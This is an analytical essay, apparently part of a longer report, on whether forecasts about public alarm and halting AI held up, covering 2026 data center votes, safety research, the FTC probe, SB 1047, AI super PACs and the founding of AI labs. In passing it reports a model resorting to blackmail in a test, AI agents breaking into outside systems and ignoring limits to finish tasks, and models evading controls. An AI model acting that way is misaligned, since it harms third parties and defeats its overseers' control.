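The vote of November 3, 2026 better supports the view that public hostility misses the danger. Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026) quotes CNBC's count of 41 local measures in 10 states to restrict data center construction, and Bloomberg's finding that only one town voted in favor of data centers. In *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*, McCauley (2026) counted 47 measures for the year up to November 13, with 46 limiting development and one favoring it.

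The campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, water and pollution. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. Voters Weigh 41 Local Measures That Could Limit Data Center Growth*, 21 of the November measures were in Ohio, and one in the town of Sunbury could endanger a $2 billion Amazon project. Clarksville, Arkansas, scheduled a December 1 vote on bonds worth up to $55 billion for a data center project, after residents collected 425 signatures for each of two referendums. McCauley points out that those referendums concern the financing, so the company could still build if it lost the vote.

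Local bans on data centers are a poor way to prevent an AI catastrophe. They apply equally to careful and reckless developers, and to data centers that train frontier models and those that store family photographs. A company blocked in one town can build in the next. If it builds abroad instead, American inspectors will have less authority over it during any later halt.

But most of these voters were trying to keep their bills down and protect their water, and a limit on local construction is a reasonable and easily enforced way to do that. It is a mistake to count the votes as failed attempts at AI safety. Yudkowsky also expected public disapproval to slow AI research but hardly affect computing power. If these votes slow anything, it is the growth of computing power rather than research.

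So his prediction of Asimov-style laws was wrong about the main laws passed so far. His broader claim that frightened legislators write unworkable rules has not been properly tested.

### Did safety research lose its standing?

Safety research has grown since 2022 by most measures, although the figures are rough. Stephen McAleese, who has tracked the size of the field, estimated that about 400 people worked full-time on reducing the risks of advanced AI in 2022 and about 1,100 in 2025. OpenAI grew from a few hundred employees to several thousand over roughly the same period, so safety researchers may have become a smaller share of the people working on advanced AI.

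Governments had no institutes for testing advanced AI before 2023. That April, Britain committed £100 million to a taskforce that became its AI Safety Institute in November. A year later, nine countries and the EU belonged to an international network of such institutes. In 2025 Britain and the United States both dropped "safety" from their institutes' names, so the word had lost some favor with politicians, but both institutes survived.

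There is less evidence on funding and publications. Private funding for safety research suffered a large loss in November 2022, when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed along with its charitable fund, an important donor. Fraud, not public hostility, caused that loss. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that safety made up about 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022. That figure provides a baseline but doesn't show whether the share changed during the years of public alarm.

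Yudkowsky expected public disapproval to hurt nonprofit research especially, because donors care more than companies do about what the public thinks. The growth since 2022 counts against this. He seems to have been wrong about who would raise the alarm. He pictured groups opposed to technology in general, who would attack safe and unsafe projects alike, but in 2023 many of the loudest warnings came from AI researchers, including people who worked on safety.

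It is harder to say whether public worry helped. The British taskforce began in the same months that Americans' concern jumped, but ChatGPT and the researchers' warnings could have caused both. Ministers might have acted on the warnings even if voters had ignored them.

Safety practices inside companies have fared worse than research. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first overall and in five of six categories, partly for its technical research and relative transparency. OpenAI led the sixth, risk assessment. But Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that the top grade was only a C+ and that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments. The institute campaigns for restraint, so it may grade strictly. Commercial competition is a more likely reason the companies weakened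 them than public hostility, which gives companies a reason to look safer.

The forecast that safety work would be "tarred with the same brush" has therefore been mostly wrong so far. It has come closest to being right about AI developers that claim to be careful, which resemble the Friendly AI project Yudkowsky had in mind. Voters who block a data center have no practical way to spare the more careful companies.

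### The Federal Trade Commission's demands

Public alarm could also do harm by making companies hide their failures. After Anthropic reported that its Claude Opus 4 model had resorted to blackmail in a test, Fortune (2025) suggested that other companies might disclose less to avoid a similar backlash.

This worry became more serious on September 30, 2026, when the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) confirmed that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Two weeks later it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for documents. Each demand was more than 50 pages long and covered security incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy (Curi (2026), in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). On October 26 the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and it had also sent such demands to people at other AI companies (Curi (2026), in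 *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*). It also planned to request information from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models and had investigated the OpenAI incident.

The FTC enforces a law against unfair or deceptive business practices. Brinsa (2026), in *AI Safety Promises Are Becoming Federal Evidence*, explains how that law could turn safety documents into evidence. If a company tells customers that its AI agents run in a "sandboxed" or "monitored" environment, the agency can ask whether the company had a reasonable basis for the claim, and the company's own tests and incident logs may show whether it did. A company that tests thoroughly and records the results gives investigators more to use against it than one that doesn't test.

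If OpenAI had kept quiet, break-ins by Anthropic's models might have stayed unknown. The models first broke into outside systems in April, but Anthropic found out only in late July, when OpenAI's disclosure led it to search its own records. The two affected organizations that Anthropic managed to reach had noticed nothing.

The law also gives companies reasons to test and report. Brinsa notes that the FTC's own guidance on unfair practices covers sellers who withhold important information or fail to produce it, so refusing to test is not a safe strategy. Speculative harm does not count as unfair, which should keep the agency from acting on general anxiety about AI. In October, a White House task force co-chaired by FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson announced that AI companies must report incidents immediately. If officials enforce that rule, companies will also take a risk by staying silent.

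So far there is no good evidence that the investigation has reduced openness. Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to let a British government institute test its latest model, but this was three weeks before the investigation became public. The same day, Anthropic promised "wide-ranging access" to the outside group that had reviewed OpenAI's incidents. Two months is also too short to judge, because a company that has started writing less down will not announce it.

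It is also unclear whether public alarm prompted the investigation. Officials told reporters that it began before OpenAI disclosed its incident on July 21. But Constantin (2026), in *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify*, also quotes a senior FTC official who said on September 30 that Ferguson had started it "a few weeks ago", which is hard to reconcile with a start before late July. The timing matters because companies will be more reluctant to disclose incidents if they think OpenAI's disclosure prompted the investigation.

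### Misinformation at the worst time

Yudkowsky also forecast that public misinformation had a good chance of peaking "at the worst possible time". He never defined that time, but he presumably meant the years when people first become able to build powerful AI, which may be now. Nobody has measured misinformation about AI consistently since 2001, so nobody can say whether it is at a peak.

Some alarming claims about AI have been wrong. In her 2025 book *Empire of AI*, the journalist Karen Hao compared the water needs of a planned Google data center in Chile with those of the local population, but a mistake in units made the ratio about a thousand times too high. She later corrected it. Accurate numbers can also be misleading. In September, Axios reported that companies and researchers were reviewing tens of thousands of incidents in which models had evaded their controls or tried to. Brinsa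 points out that many of these attempts failed, that some came from tests meant to provoke such behavior, and that most are not known to have hurt anyone.

Yudkowsky worried about errors that make AI look frightening in the wrong way, such as imagining it as a film villain that longs to dominate people. False reassurance could do just as much harm, and a president who calls the warnings exaggerated reaches more people than any book about data centers. Scoring the forecast would require measuring both kinds of error and setting a date for "the worst possible time".

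## Organized opposition to AI safety since 2023

Polls show that the public is wary of AI, but they don't show that it resents people who want to slow AI down. Those people do face organized, well-funded opposition, which no text from the 2000s predicted. Their opponents include venture capitalists, some AI companies and, since 2025, the White House.

### The accelerationists

Effective accelerationism began on Twitter in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT and the Future of Life Institute's letter. Its name plays on effective altruism, a movement to do as much good as possible, whose donors had funded much of the research on AI risk. Its best-known founder posted as "Beff Jezos" until *Forbes* identified him in December 2023 as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist who had worked at Google. His followers mocked people who wanted to slow AI as "decels" and "doomers". The movement was mostly jokes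 and slogans until investors took it up.

The most prominent of these investors was Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), he defined accelerationism as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He cited Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns, which holds that technological advances speed up further advances. Kurzweil had argued in 2000 that stopping would do too much harm, but Andreessen wanted people to speed up deliberately. 404 Media reported that his list of enemies included "existential risk" and the "Precautionary Principle", the rule that people should prove a new technology safe before using it.

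Andreessen also wrote that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives" and called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". This is a harsher version of Kurzweil's point about patients who would go without treatment. About 60 million people die each year, so if advanced AI would prevent a tenth of those deaths, a one-year delay would lead to roughly 6 million more deaths. But with about 8 billion people alive, the delay would still save lives on balance if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points (6 million ÷ 8 billion). Andreessen's argument therefore works only if the danger from AI is tiny or a year's delay would hardly reduce it.

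Marc Andreessen thought the danger was tiny. In June 2023, less than three months after the call for a six-month pause, he published "Why AI Will Save the World", an essay containing most of the arguments that opponents of restraint still make. He argued that fears of a murderous AI were unscientific because nobody had offered a testable hypothesis. He also warned that regulation would leave a few large companies in control of AI, and that the greatest risk was that China would dominate the technology while America held back. The break-ins by AI agents in 2026 are partly the kind of evidence he asked for, since the agents ignored limits to finish a task, but they fall far short of a catastrophe.

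### The fight over California's SB 1047

The argument became a political fight in February 2024, when the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047. In its final form, the bill covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut down every copy of a model under their control. The bill would have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass deaths or $500 million of damage from a cyberattack. If a violation caused harm, the state could have sought a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training.

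Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk supported SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, as did more than 100 employees of leading AI companies. Anthropic asked for amendments, received many of them, and then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill.

OpenAI argued that Congress, not individual states, should set the rules for frontier models. Other opponents worried that developers might stop releasing open models if they were liable for what strangers did with them, since developers cannot control that use. AI would then be left to the few companies that sell access to closed models. Wiener addressed part of this objection by limiting the shutdown rule to copies the developer controlled and by shifting responsibility to anyone who spent at least $10 million modifying a model.

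Some of the campaign was misleading. An early draft of the bill made it perjury to lie to the state about a safety plan, and opponents warned that start-up founders could go to prison over honest mistakes. But perjury requires a deliberate lie, and the draft covered only models that were very expensive to train. Wiener removed the provision in August.

The political arm of the nonprofit Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and the center had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy. Opponents described the bill as the project of a few wealthy donors, though the companies and investors on their own side had far more money and a direct financial interest in the outcome. There is no reliable total for either side's spending, because California's lobbying reports do not break it down by bill.

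The legislature passed SB 1047 by a wide margin, and Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) attributes the veto to concerns that the bill was too broad and would stifle innovation. Newsom also complained that it covered only the largest models, which might give the public a false sense of security, whereas most of the industry had wanted it to cover less.

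A year later, Newsom signed SB 53, which kept SB 1047's written safety plans and incident reports but dropped the audits, the shutdown rule and the ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk. California still regulated frontier models, but the opponents of SB 1047 had removed the parts of the bill that could have stopped a company from releasing one.

### Attempts to override the states

After the California fight, opponents of regulation tried to take away the states' power to regulate AI. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed, by a single vote, a budget bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Supporters argued that small companies could not cope with 50 different sets of rules and that the confusion would help China.

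On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the ban. Seventeen Republican governors had objected to it, along with 40 state attorneys general, child-safety groups and musicians who wanted protection from AI imitations of their voices. Few of these opponents were thinking about superintelligence, and advocates of AI safety could not have won a vote like that alone. The result is better evidence that states protect their powers than that senators fear a catastrophe.

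Republican leaders failed to add a similar ban to the annual defense bill. On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order instead. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and the Commerce Department to list burdensome state laws and withhold some broadband money from the states that had them. It singled out Colorado's law against discrimination by AI, which does not address catastrophic risk.

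Only a court or Congress can cancel a state law, not an executive order, and Congress had not passed an override by early December 2026. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act within days of Trump's order. But the threat and the lobbying may have had some effect, because before signing she negotiated changes that brought the act closer to California's law and cut its largest fines by 90%.

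### Leading the Future and its rivals

Opponents of state regulation within the industry also began to spend heavily on elections. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, started in August 2025 with about $100 million. Super PACs are political funds that may spend unlimited sums as long as they do not coordinate with candidates. By April 2026, the network and its affiliates had announced more than $140 million in donations, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

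The fund wants light regulation and one national set of rules in place of state laws. Andreessen and his business partner Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among the largest donors (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Stan's earlier article, *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026), described the fund's purpose as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

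Its main rival, Public First, wants stronger safeguards and has significant backing from Anthropic. In February 2026 Anthropic promised $20 million to a related nonprofit, saying it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while opponents of regulation raised vast sums, according to the radio station WYSU (2026). Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic barred the nonprofit from spending the money on elections, but that Dario Amodei personally gave Public First $1 million.

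By late June, groups on the safety side, which favored more regulation, had spent nearly $28 million on the 2026 elections, compared with $22 million for groups that favored less, according to figures Rogelberg cites.

Their largest fight was over the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where one of the candidates was Alex Bores, a state assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act. Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him. Public First spent about $15 million supporting him, and its allies brought the total to $19 million. Bores finished second to Micah Lasher, who then promised to pursue the same AI regulation and told both companies he would not take his cues from them.

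Bores's defeat might still frighten other politicians. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, told Rogelberg that such spending is partly a signal that anyone who regulates AI without the industry's input will become a target. But people had expected Lasher to win, and former mayor Michael Bloomberg had given $10 million to support him, so a careful politician would not conclude that AI money decided the race.

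By the summer, 25 of the 26 candidates that Leading the Future had backed in completed primaries had won, but a fund can achieve a record like that by supporting people who would have won anyway. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, found this pattern in the results of Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's fund. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were favorites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones.

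The AI funds did badly in November's close races. The table shows four of them, with sums from Stan's report and White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*.

| Race | Spending by AI funds | Result in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | $4.8 million for Darline Graham from funds linked to Leading the Future | Graham lost |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout from Leading the Future, in her primary; $612,000 against her from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation | Buckhout lost |
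| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 for Rhett Marques from Public First, in his primary | Marques lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 against Gabe Evans from Public First | Evans lost |

White puts the AI money behind Graham at nearly $4.1 million, so the first sum is uncertain. Graham's opponent had called her "Data Center Darline", which suggests that a link to AI had become a liability. But it was a good year for Democrats, and most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, so these results cannot show that voters were punishing candidates for siding with the industry.

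The funds seem to have doubted that voters would like their message. The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that one Leading the Future ad praised a Texas Republican, Chris Gober, as a "MAGA warrior" and promised technology investment to "defeat China" without explicitly mentioning AI. According to Sledge, the AI networks spent $50.7 million in primaries, and by late October only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. That month, Sam Altman said that AI money in politics was clearly not working. The spending may even have helped the other side, since it made AI a more visible issue for voters, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

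### Legal demands on nonprofit critics

In 2025 OpenAI subpoenaed documents from at least seven nonprofits that had criticized it. They included Encode, which had co-sponsored SB 1047, and the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' promises. OpenAI was defending itself against a lawsuit by Elon Musk, who wanted to stop it from becoming a more conventional company. The company said it needed to know whether Musk was secretly funding its critics.

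OpenAI had some reason to question Encode, which had filed a brief in support of Musk's position. But it also demanded Encode's communications about SB 53, which had little to do with Musk's claims. Encode's lawyer, Nathan Calvin, said a sheriff's deputy had delivered the demand to his home, and he accused OpenAI of intimidation. OpenAI's head of mission alignment, Joshua Achiam, wrote publicly that this "doesn't seem great".

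A subpoena costs a large company little, but a nonprofit with two or three employees may need to hire a lawyer. The Midas Project's founder also said that insurers had refused to cover his group because of the dispute. If OpenAI meant to silence anyone, the demands do not seem to have achieved much, since Encode and the Midas Project both continued to criticize the company and Newsom signed SB 53, though any smaller groups that decided to avoid the subject would probably not have announced it.

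### Sacks and "regulatory capture"

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who advises Trump, has been the most powerful opponent of a slowdown after Trump himself. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using fear to get the government to regulate in its favor. When the heads of the leading companies endorsed a slower pace in September 2026, Sacks said "I think this is becoming a panic" (CBS News, *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*). Hallas (2026) reported in *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* that Sacks also suggested that a researcher's resignation from Anthropic, which had drawn attention to the issue, was "orchestrated".

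He repeated the charge of regulatory capture after Amodei outlined legislation in November, this time with an economic argument. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes him saying that audits and assessments are "fixed costs that big labs can absorb". He thought the plan would not work at all for the many small custom models businesses now use.

Sacks is right that fixed costs burden small companies more. Suppose complying with a law costs any company $20 million a year. That is 0.1% of revenue for a company that earns $20 billion, but half the revenue of one that earns $40 million. The usual remedy is to exempt small companies. California applies its most extensive requirements only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue, for whom the same cost would be less than 4% of revenue. Amodei's waiting period would also apply only to frontier models,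 which few small companies can afford to build.

As VandeHei and Allen point out, safety advocates have long worried about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards. Regulating those models will burden small developers, which Sacks opposes, but exempting them will leave a gap, which Newsom objected to in SB 1047. A bill that satisfied either man would probably displease the other.

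Sacks's charge is also about motives. Andreessen had made the same point in 2023 with a phrase from the economist Bruce Yandle, "Baptists and bootleggers". During Prohibition, Baptists supported the ban on alcohol because they thought drinking was harmful, while bootleggers profited from it. Anthropic could be a bootlegger, since a rule that slows everyone may protect whoever is ahead. But Anthropic's gain from a law would not be evidence that AI is safe, just as the bootleggers' profits were not evidence that alcohol was harmless.

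The companies' motives are also more mixed than the charge suggests. On November 30, the day Amodei published his outline, Altman and Brockman published a memo calling for shared limits on how far superintelligence may surpass people. Brockman was already one of the largest donors to a fund that supports light regulation. He could consistently support a single national rule and oppose state laws, but so far his money has mainly gone to opposing existing laws. Large companies also opposed SB 1047, which is surprising if safety laws mainly help them.

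### What provoked the opposition

The AI industry would probably have fought binding rules even without calls for a pause, because other industries fight them too. Makers and users of ozone-destroying chemicals formed an alliance against regulation in 1980. By White's count, cryptocurrency companies spent about $170 million on the 2026 midterms, although hardly anyone considers cryptocurrency an extinction risk. Their fund, Fairshake, was the model for the AI super PACs.

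OpenAI was lobbying before the pause campaign began. In September 2022, six months before the open letter, it told European officials that a general-purpose model like GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system, according to documents that TIME later published. Trump's attack on the Colorado law also suggests that AI regulation would have met opposition without the campaign. The industry opposed that law too, although people who believe AI could kill everyone had little to do with it.

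The 2023 letter seems to have provoked a public dispute. Accelerationism was older, but the letter gave it a concrete proposal to oppose, and Andreessen's essays that year argued against slowing AI. The organized spending came later, in response to bills. Leading the Future started 29 months after the letter but less than a year after the veto of SB 1047, while the RAISE Act was waiting for Hochul's signature. Its first announced target was Bores, who had written part of a binding law.

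Kovacevich agrees that legislation was the cause. He told Rogelberg that without Anthropic's efforts to advance state laws, he didn't think "any of this would have happened necessarily". He has a reason to blame Anthropic because he represents technology companies, but the dates support his account.

Alarm about AI did much to bring about the bills. The Center for AI Safety, whose political arm helped sponsor SB 1047, had also organized a 2023 statement comparing the risk of extinction from AI to pandemics and nuclear war. Without that movement, California's legislature might not have considered a law on catastrophic risk in 2024. So the advocates of restraint did help create the organized opposition, mainly by coming close to passing a law that would have cost companies money. To avoid that opposition, they would have had to ask for nothing that mattered to those companies.

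### What the opposition has won and lost

| What opponents of regulation wanted | Outcome by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No federal reporting rules for frontier models | Won in January 2025, when Trump revoked President Biden's order requiring developers to report safety tests |
| No SB 1047 | Won, but California passed a weaker law a year later |
| A federal ban on state AI laws | Lost in the Senate, 99–1, and lost again in the defense bill |
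| State laws struck down through Trump's executive order | The laws in California and New York survive |
| The defeat of Bores | Won, but the winner supports similar regulation |
| No government slowdown | Won so far |

The opposition has done best with governors and presidents and worst with legislatures. Its two clearest victories, the veto of SB 1047 and the end of Biden's reporting rules, each needed only one person's signature. Andreessen and Horowitz endorsed Trump in July 2024, soon after the Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and Sacks had raised money for Trump's campaign before joining his administration. These ties probably helped the opposition more than the $79 million that AI super PACs on both sides spent on House and Senate races.

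Even so, opponents are only part of the reason there was no slowdown. Trump had his own reasons to reject one, including rivalry with China, and Congress often fails to act on problems even when no industry is spending money to stop it. VandeHei and Allen found no new laws in the eleven weeks after Amodei's September appeal.

The fear that campaigning for restraint would create powerful enemies has therefore come partly true, but people in AI safety were partly wrong about who those enemies would be. Grace's 2022 list of reasons for not trying included the worry that AI researchers would turn hostile. Instead, many employees of AI companies signed the July 2026 statement, and the most determined resistance came from investors and officials close to them.

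## Whether saying that AI could not be stopped helped to start the race

Someone who fears AI and believes that nobody can stop it may decide to build it before less careful people do. Several founders of today's leading AI companies reasoned roughly this way. Ben's Bites' *A deep dive into the founding of DeepMind, OpenAI, and Anthropic* quotes *The New York Times* as saying that the people most afraid of AI "decided they should be the ones to build it". If the early critics of a halt convinced these founders that AI could not be stopped, those critics helped start the race.

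### Selective support

Yudkowsky's 2001 advice was to speed up the technology one likes, which he called "selective support." His institute followed that advice with its own Friendly AI project, and it hoped to persuade other projects to adopt the same principles. He did not expect a careful project to fall far behind careless ones, because he thought making an AI friendly would take at most a tenth as much programming as the rest of the work. If safety adds so little work, building first is a much more attractive response to a danger that cannot be stopped.

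The institute never built a powerful AI. MIRI (2025) describes its main work from 2000 to about 2022 as technical research on how to build such AI without a catastrophe. The institute probably affected the race more through the people it brought together. According to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, it held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit, from 2006 to 2012, and the investor Peter Thiel donated to it. The New Atlantis describes a 2009 summit panel where Thiel and Yudkowsky both talked about saving the world.

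Thiel soon became the first major funder of DeepMind, which Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in 2010. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares write that their institute introduced Hassabis and Legg to Thiel, and that they now view this with "ambivalence or regret".

The introduction shows that Yudkowsky's circle helped DeepMind, but not that his forecast did. According to McDowell (2026), Hassabis told investors in 2010 that the plan was to solve intelligence and then use it to solve everything else. A scientist with that ambition would want to build AI whether or not anyone could stop it. Legg did worry about the danger, and told TIME that he used to raise the risks of human-level AI with people to see how they reacted, because many found the subject "completely bonkers". But his worry doesn't show that he thought a halt was impossible.

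### Altman's email of May 2015

Google bought DeepMind in 2014, after Elon Musk, an early investor, had tried to buy it himself. A *Book review* of Sebastian Mallaby's history of the company, *The Infinity Machine*, says Musk may have prompted Google's interest by bragging to Larry Page, Google's co-founder, about his investment. Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power.

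On May 25, 2015, Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI. He thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If AI was going to happen anyway, he continued, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI", with a nonprofit holding the technology for the world. Musk replied two hours later that this was "probably worth a conversation". They announced OpenAI that December. Their later legal dispute made the exchange public, and it appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*.

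Altman wrote this privately, before the company existed, so it is better evidence of his reasoning than his later public statements. But he did not explain why he thought nobody could stop AI. He knew some of the debate, having recommended Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* on his blog three months earlier. The Spectator's *The end is nigh* quotes a later post in which he called Yudkowsky "critical in the decision" to start OpenAI. In the same post, he said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in human-level AI, so he may have been crediting him with spreading excitement about AI rather than pessimism about stopping it. He may also have been teasing a critic.

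A person can believe that AI is unstoppable and still decline to build it. To justify starting a company, a founder must also think that the current leader would handle AI badly and that a newcomer could catch up. Musk firmly believed that DeepMind, then the leader, would handle it badly, though none of the early critics had warned him about its co-founder Demis Hassabis. In February 2016 he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress", and Transformer's *New OpenAI emails reveal a long history of mistrust* reports his fear that Hassabis could create an "AGI dictatorship".

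OpenAI's founding immediately made the competition more expensive. Musk wanted to announce a $1 billion commitment, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to everyone on his team. The next day, OpenAI raised each founding researcher's salary from $175,000 to $275,000.

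### Anthropic's bet

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI and started their own company in 2021. According to Anthropic's *Core Views on AI Safety*, they thought AI might matter as much as the industrial revolution and were not confident that it would go well. In *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' values, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) call the decision to build AI "a calculated bet" based on the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless. They add that "a wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably proceed with more caution and less commercial pressure.

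Amodei had heard Yudkowsky's version of this argument in person. He took part in the 2013 "just go do it" conversation that Open Philanthropy published, but as a skeptic of the institute's methods. He already expected someone, probably Google, to build machine vision comparable to a human's within 10 or 20 years. He could have concluded just from watching Google that AI was coming.

Anthropic's reasoning starts from the premise that powerful AI is coming regardless, and each new AI company makes that premise more likely to be true. OpenAI's founders pointed to Google, and Anthropic's founders could point to both. Musk started xAI in 2023, after leaving OpenAI, and Hagy (2023) wrote that Musk and Altman were racing each other to build AI out of fear that it could wipe out humanity. Each founder was right that the others would not stop, partly because they had all reasoned the same way.

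### Would the race have started anyway?

This debate contributed almost nothing to the technique behind today's AI. Geoffrey Hinton and other academics worked on neural networks for decades, and Hinton won a Nobel Prize for that work, as Slashdot's *After Winning Nobel Prize, Geoffrey Hinton Said He Was Proud* notes. His student Ilya Sutskever helped create AlexNet and worked at Google before he co-founded OpenAI. Google researchers invented the transformer in 2017.

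Large companies were also investing heavily before OpenAI existed. One of OpenAI's founding researchers had a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook's AI laboratory. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, called Musk's fears about AI "hysterical" in 2016. Zuckerberg did not think AI was very dangerous, so he could spend money on it without believing it was unstoppable.

However, these companies mostly wanted better products, such as image recognition and translation, and few people were openly trying to build human-level AI. "It's impossible to overstate how nonmainstream AGI was in 2014," Altman said later, according to Fortune (2025), adding that people were afraid to talk to him. Founders often exaggerate how isolated they were at the start, but Legg remembered a similar reaction.

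Google also had a capable chatbot before ChatGPT but had not released it widely, so without OpenAI the public race would probably have started later, perhaps by a year or several. But Google had the transformer, DeepMind and its own AI chips, and it seems very unlikely that it would have left the idea unused for decades.

The delay might have been longer if DeepMind had not been founded either. But Hassabis might have found another investor if he had never met Thiel. The *Infinity Machine* review argues, in discussing DeepMind's sale, that OpenAI and Anthropic later showed an independent laboratory could raise enough money, though with difficulty.

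Better evidence could narrow the range of guesses, but it would have to date from before ChatGPT, because companies that joined the race afterward, including many Chinese ones, may have been copying OpenAI. Google's and Facebook's internal plans from 2015 to 2022 would help most. OpenAI changed little if their executives had already approved very large language models for sale to the public, but a great deal if they approved them only after seeing OpenAI's. Letters from early employees could show how many joined because they thought AI was coming anyway, and how many just wanted interesting, well-paid work.

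### What a different answer could have changed

Suppose the early critics had told worried readers that a halt would be very difficult but was worth preparing for. Some of those readers might have stayed out of the industry, leaving fewer competitors. Whether that would have been safer depends on how much a race makes everyone cut corners. Say that Google alone would have a 50% chance of building powerful AI safely, while a more careful newcomer would have a 70% chance and would be equally likely to finish first. The chance of a safe outcome with both companies is then:

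- If competition does not affect safety: (50% + 70%) ÷ 2 = 60%
- If competition costs each company 15 percentage points: (35% + 55%) ÷ 2 = 45%

In this invented case, the newcomer makes the world safer only if each company loses less than 10 points to competition. Altman did not consider that loss in his May 2015 email. The newcomer also has to stay more careful than its rival. Musk later complained that the nonprofit he had helped start as a counterweight to Google had become a "maximum-profit company" effectively controlled by Microsoft, as Fortune (2023) reported.

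Founding a company did give some people worried about AI influence they would otherwise have lacked. In September 2026, Amodei won the backing of the heads of three rival companies for a slowdown, which a researcher who had stayed out of the industry on principle could hardly have done.

The clearest harm from assuming that AI was unstoppable may have been a delay in approaching governments. In June 2015 Altman and Musk were planning an open letter on AI regulation. Altman proposed releasing it after the laboratory was under way, with a message that began "now that we are doing this", and Musk agreed. Internal Tech Emails' *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk* reproduces the exchange. The opening paragraphs they drafted for the launch that December did not mention regulation. Altman had promised in May to "aggressively support all regulation", but he treated it as something to seek after joining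 the race.

MIRI did not turn to public warnings until around 2022. Amodei wrote in 2026 that safety advocates, including Anthropic, had focused on modest measures such as transparency laws and export controls because these "felt like all that was possible". People seldom ask governments for larger measures that they expect to be refused, and officials have little reason to study how they would carry out measures that nobody has requested.

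Governments might have ignored an earlier warning, as they ignored Joy's. Even experts disagreed about what a government should control. In February 2016 Sutskever, OpenAI's leading scientist, told Musk that powerful ideas from top people mattered more than massive clusters of computers, and that nobody could tell whether computers were still too slow. If an official had asked him that year how to stop AI, he probably would not have suggested controlling chips. Hibbard and Gwern had already written about controlling chip production, but few people were developing their ideas. A modest research program begun in 2005 could have given governments a tested plan by 2023, though they might not have used it.

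### How much credit the forecast loses

The critics deserve credit for predicting that nobody would make a serious effort to halt AI, but not for any part they played in discouraging that effort. Suppose, for example, that a reader is evenly divided between two views. The first is that a halt was impossible whatever anyone did, and the second is that people would have had a 40% chance of achieving one if nobody had discouraged them. No halt has happened, which was certain on the first view and 60% likely on the second, so the reader's confidence in the first view should rise from 50% to 62.5%.

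Now suppose the forecast itself discouraged so many people that the chance of a halt fell from 40% to 5%. The absence of a halt was then 95% likely even on the second view, so it barely favors the first view, and the reader's confidence in that view should rise only to about 51%.

The forecast's actual influence was probably much smaller than in that example. It plausibly affected a few founders, and through them the timing of the race and the number of companies in it. There is no sign that it affected Trump or Xi, who had their own reasons to reject a slower pace. The forecast also could not change how many factories make advanced chips, so it did not affect whether governments could enforce a halt they had agreed to.

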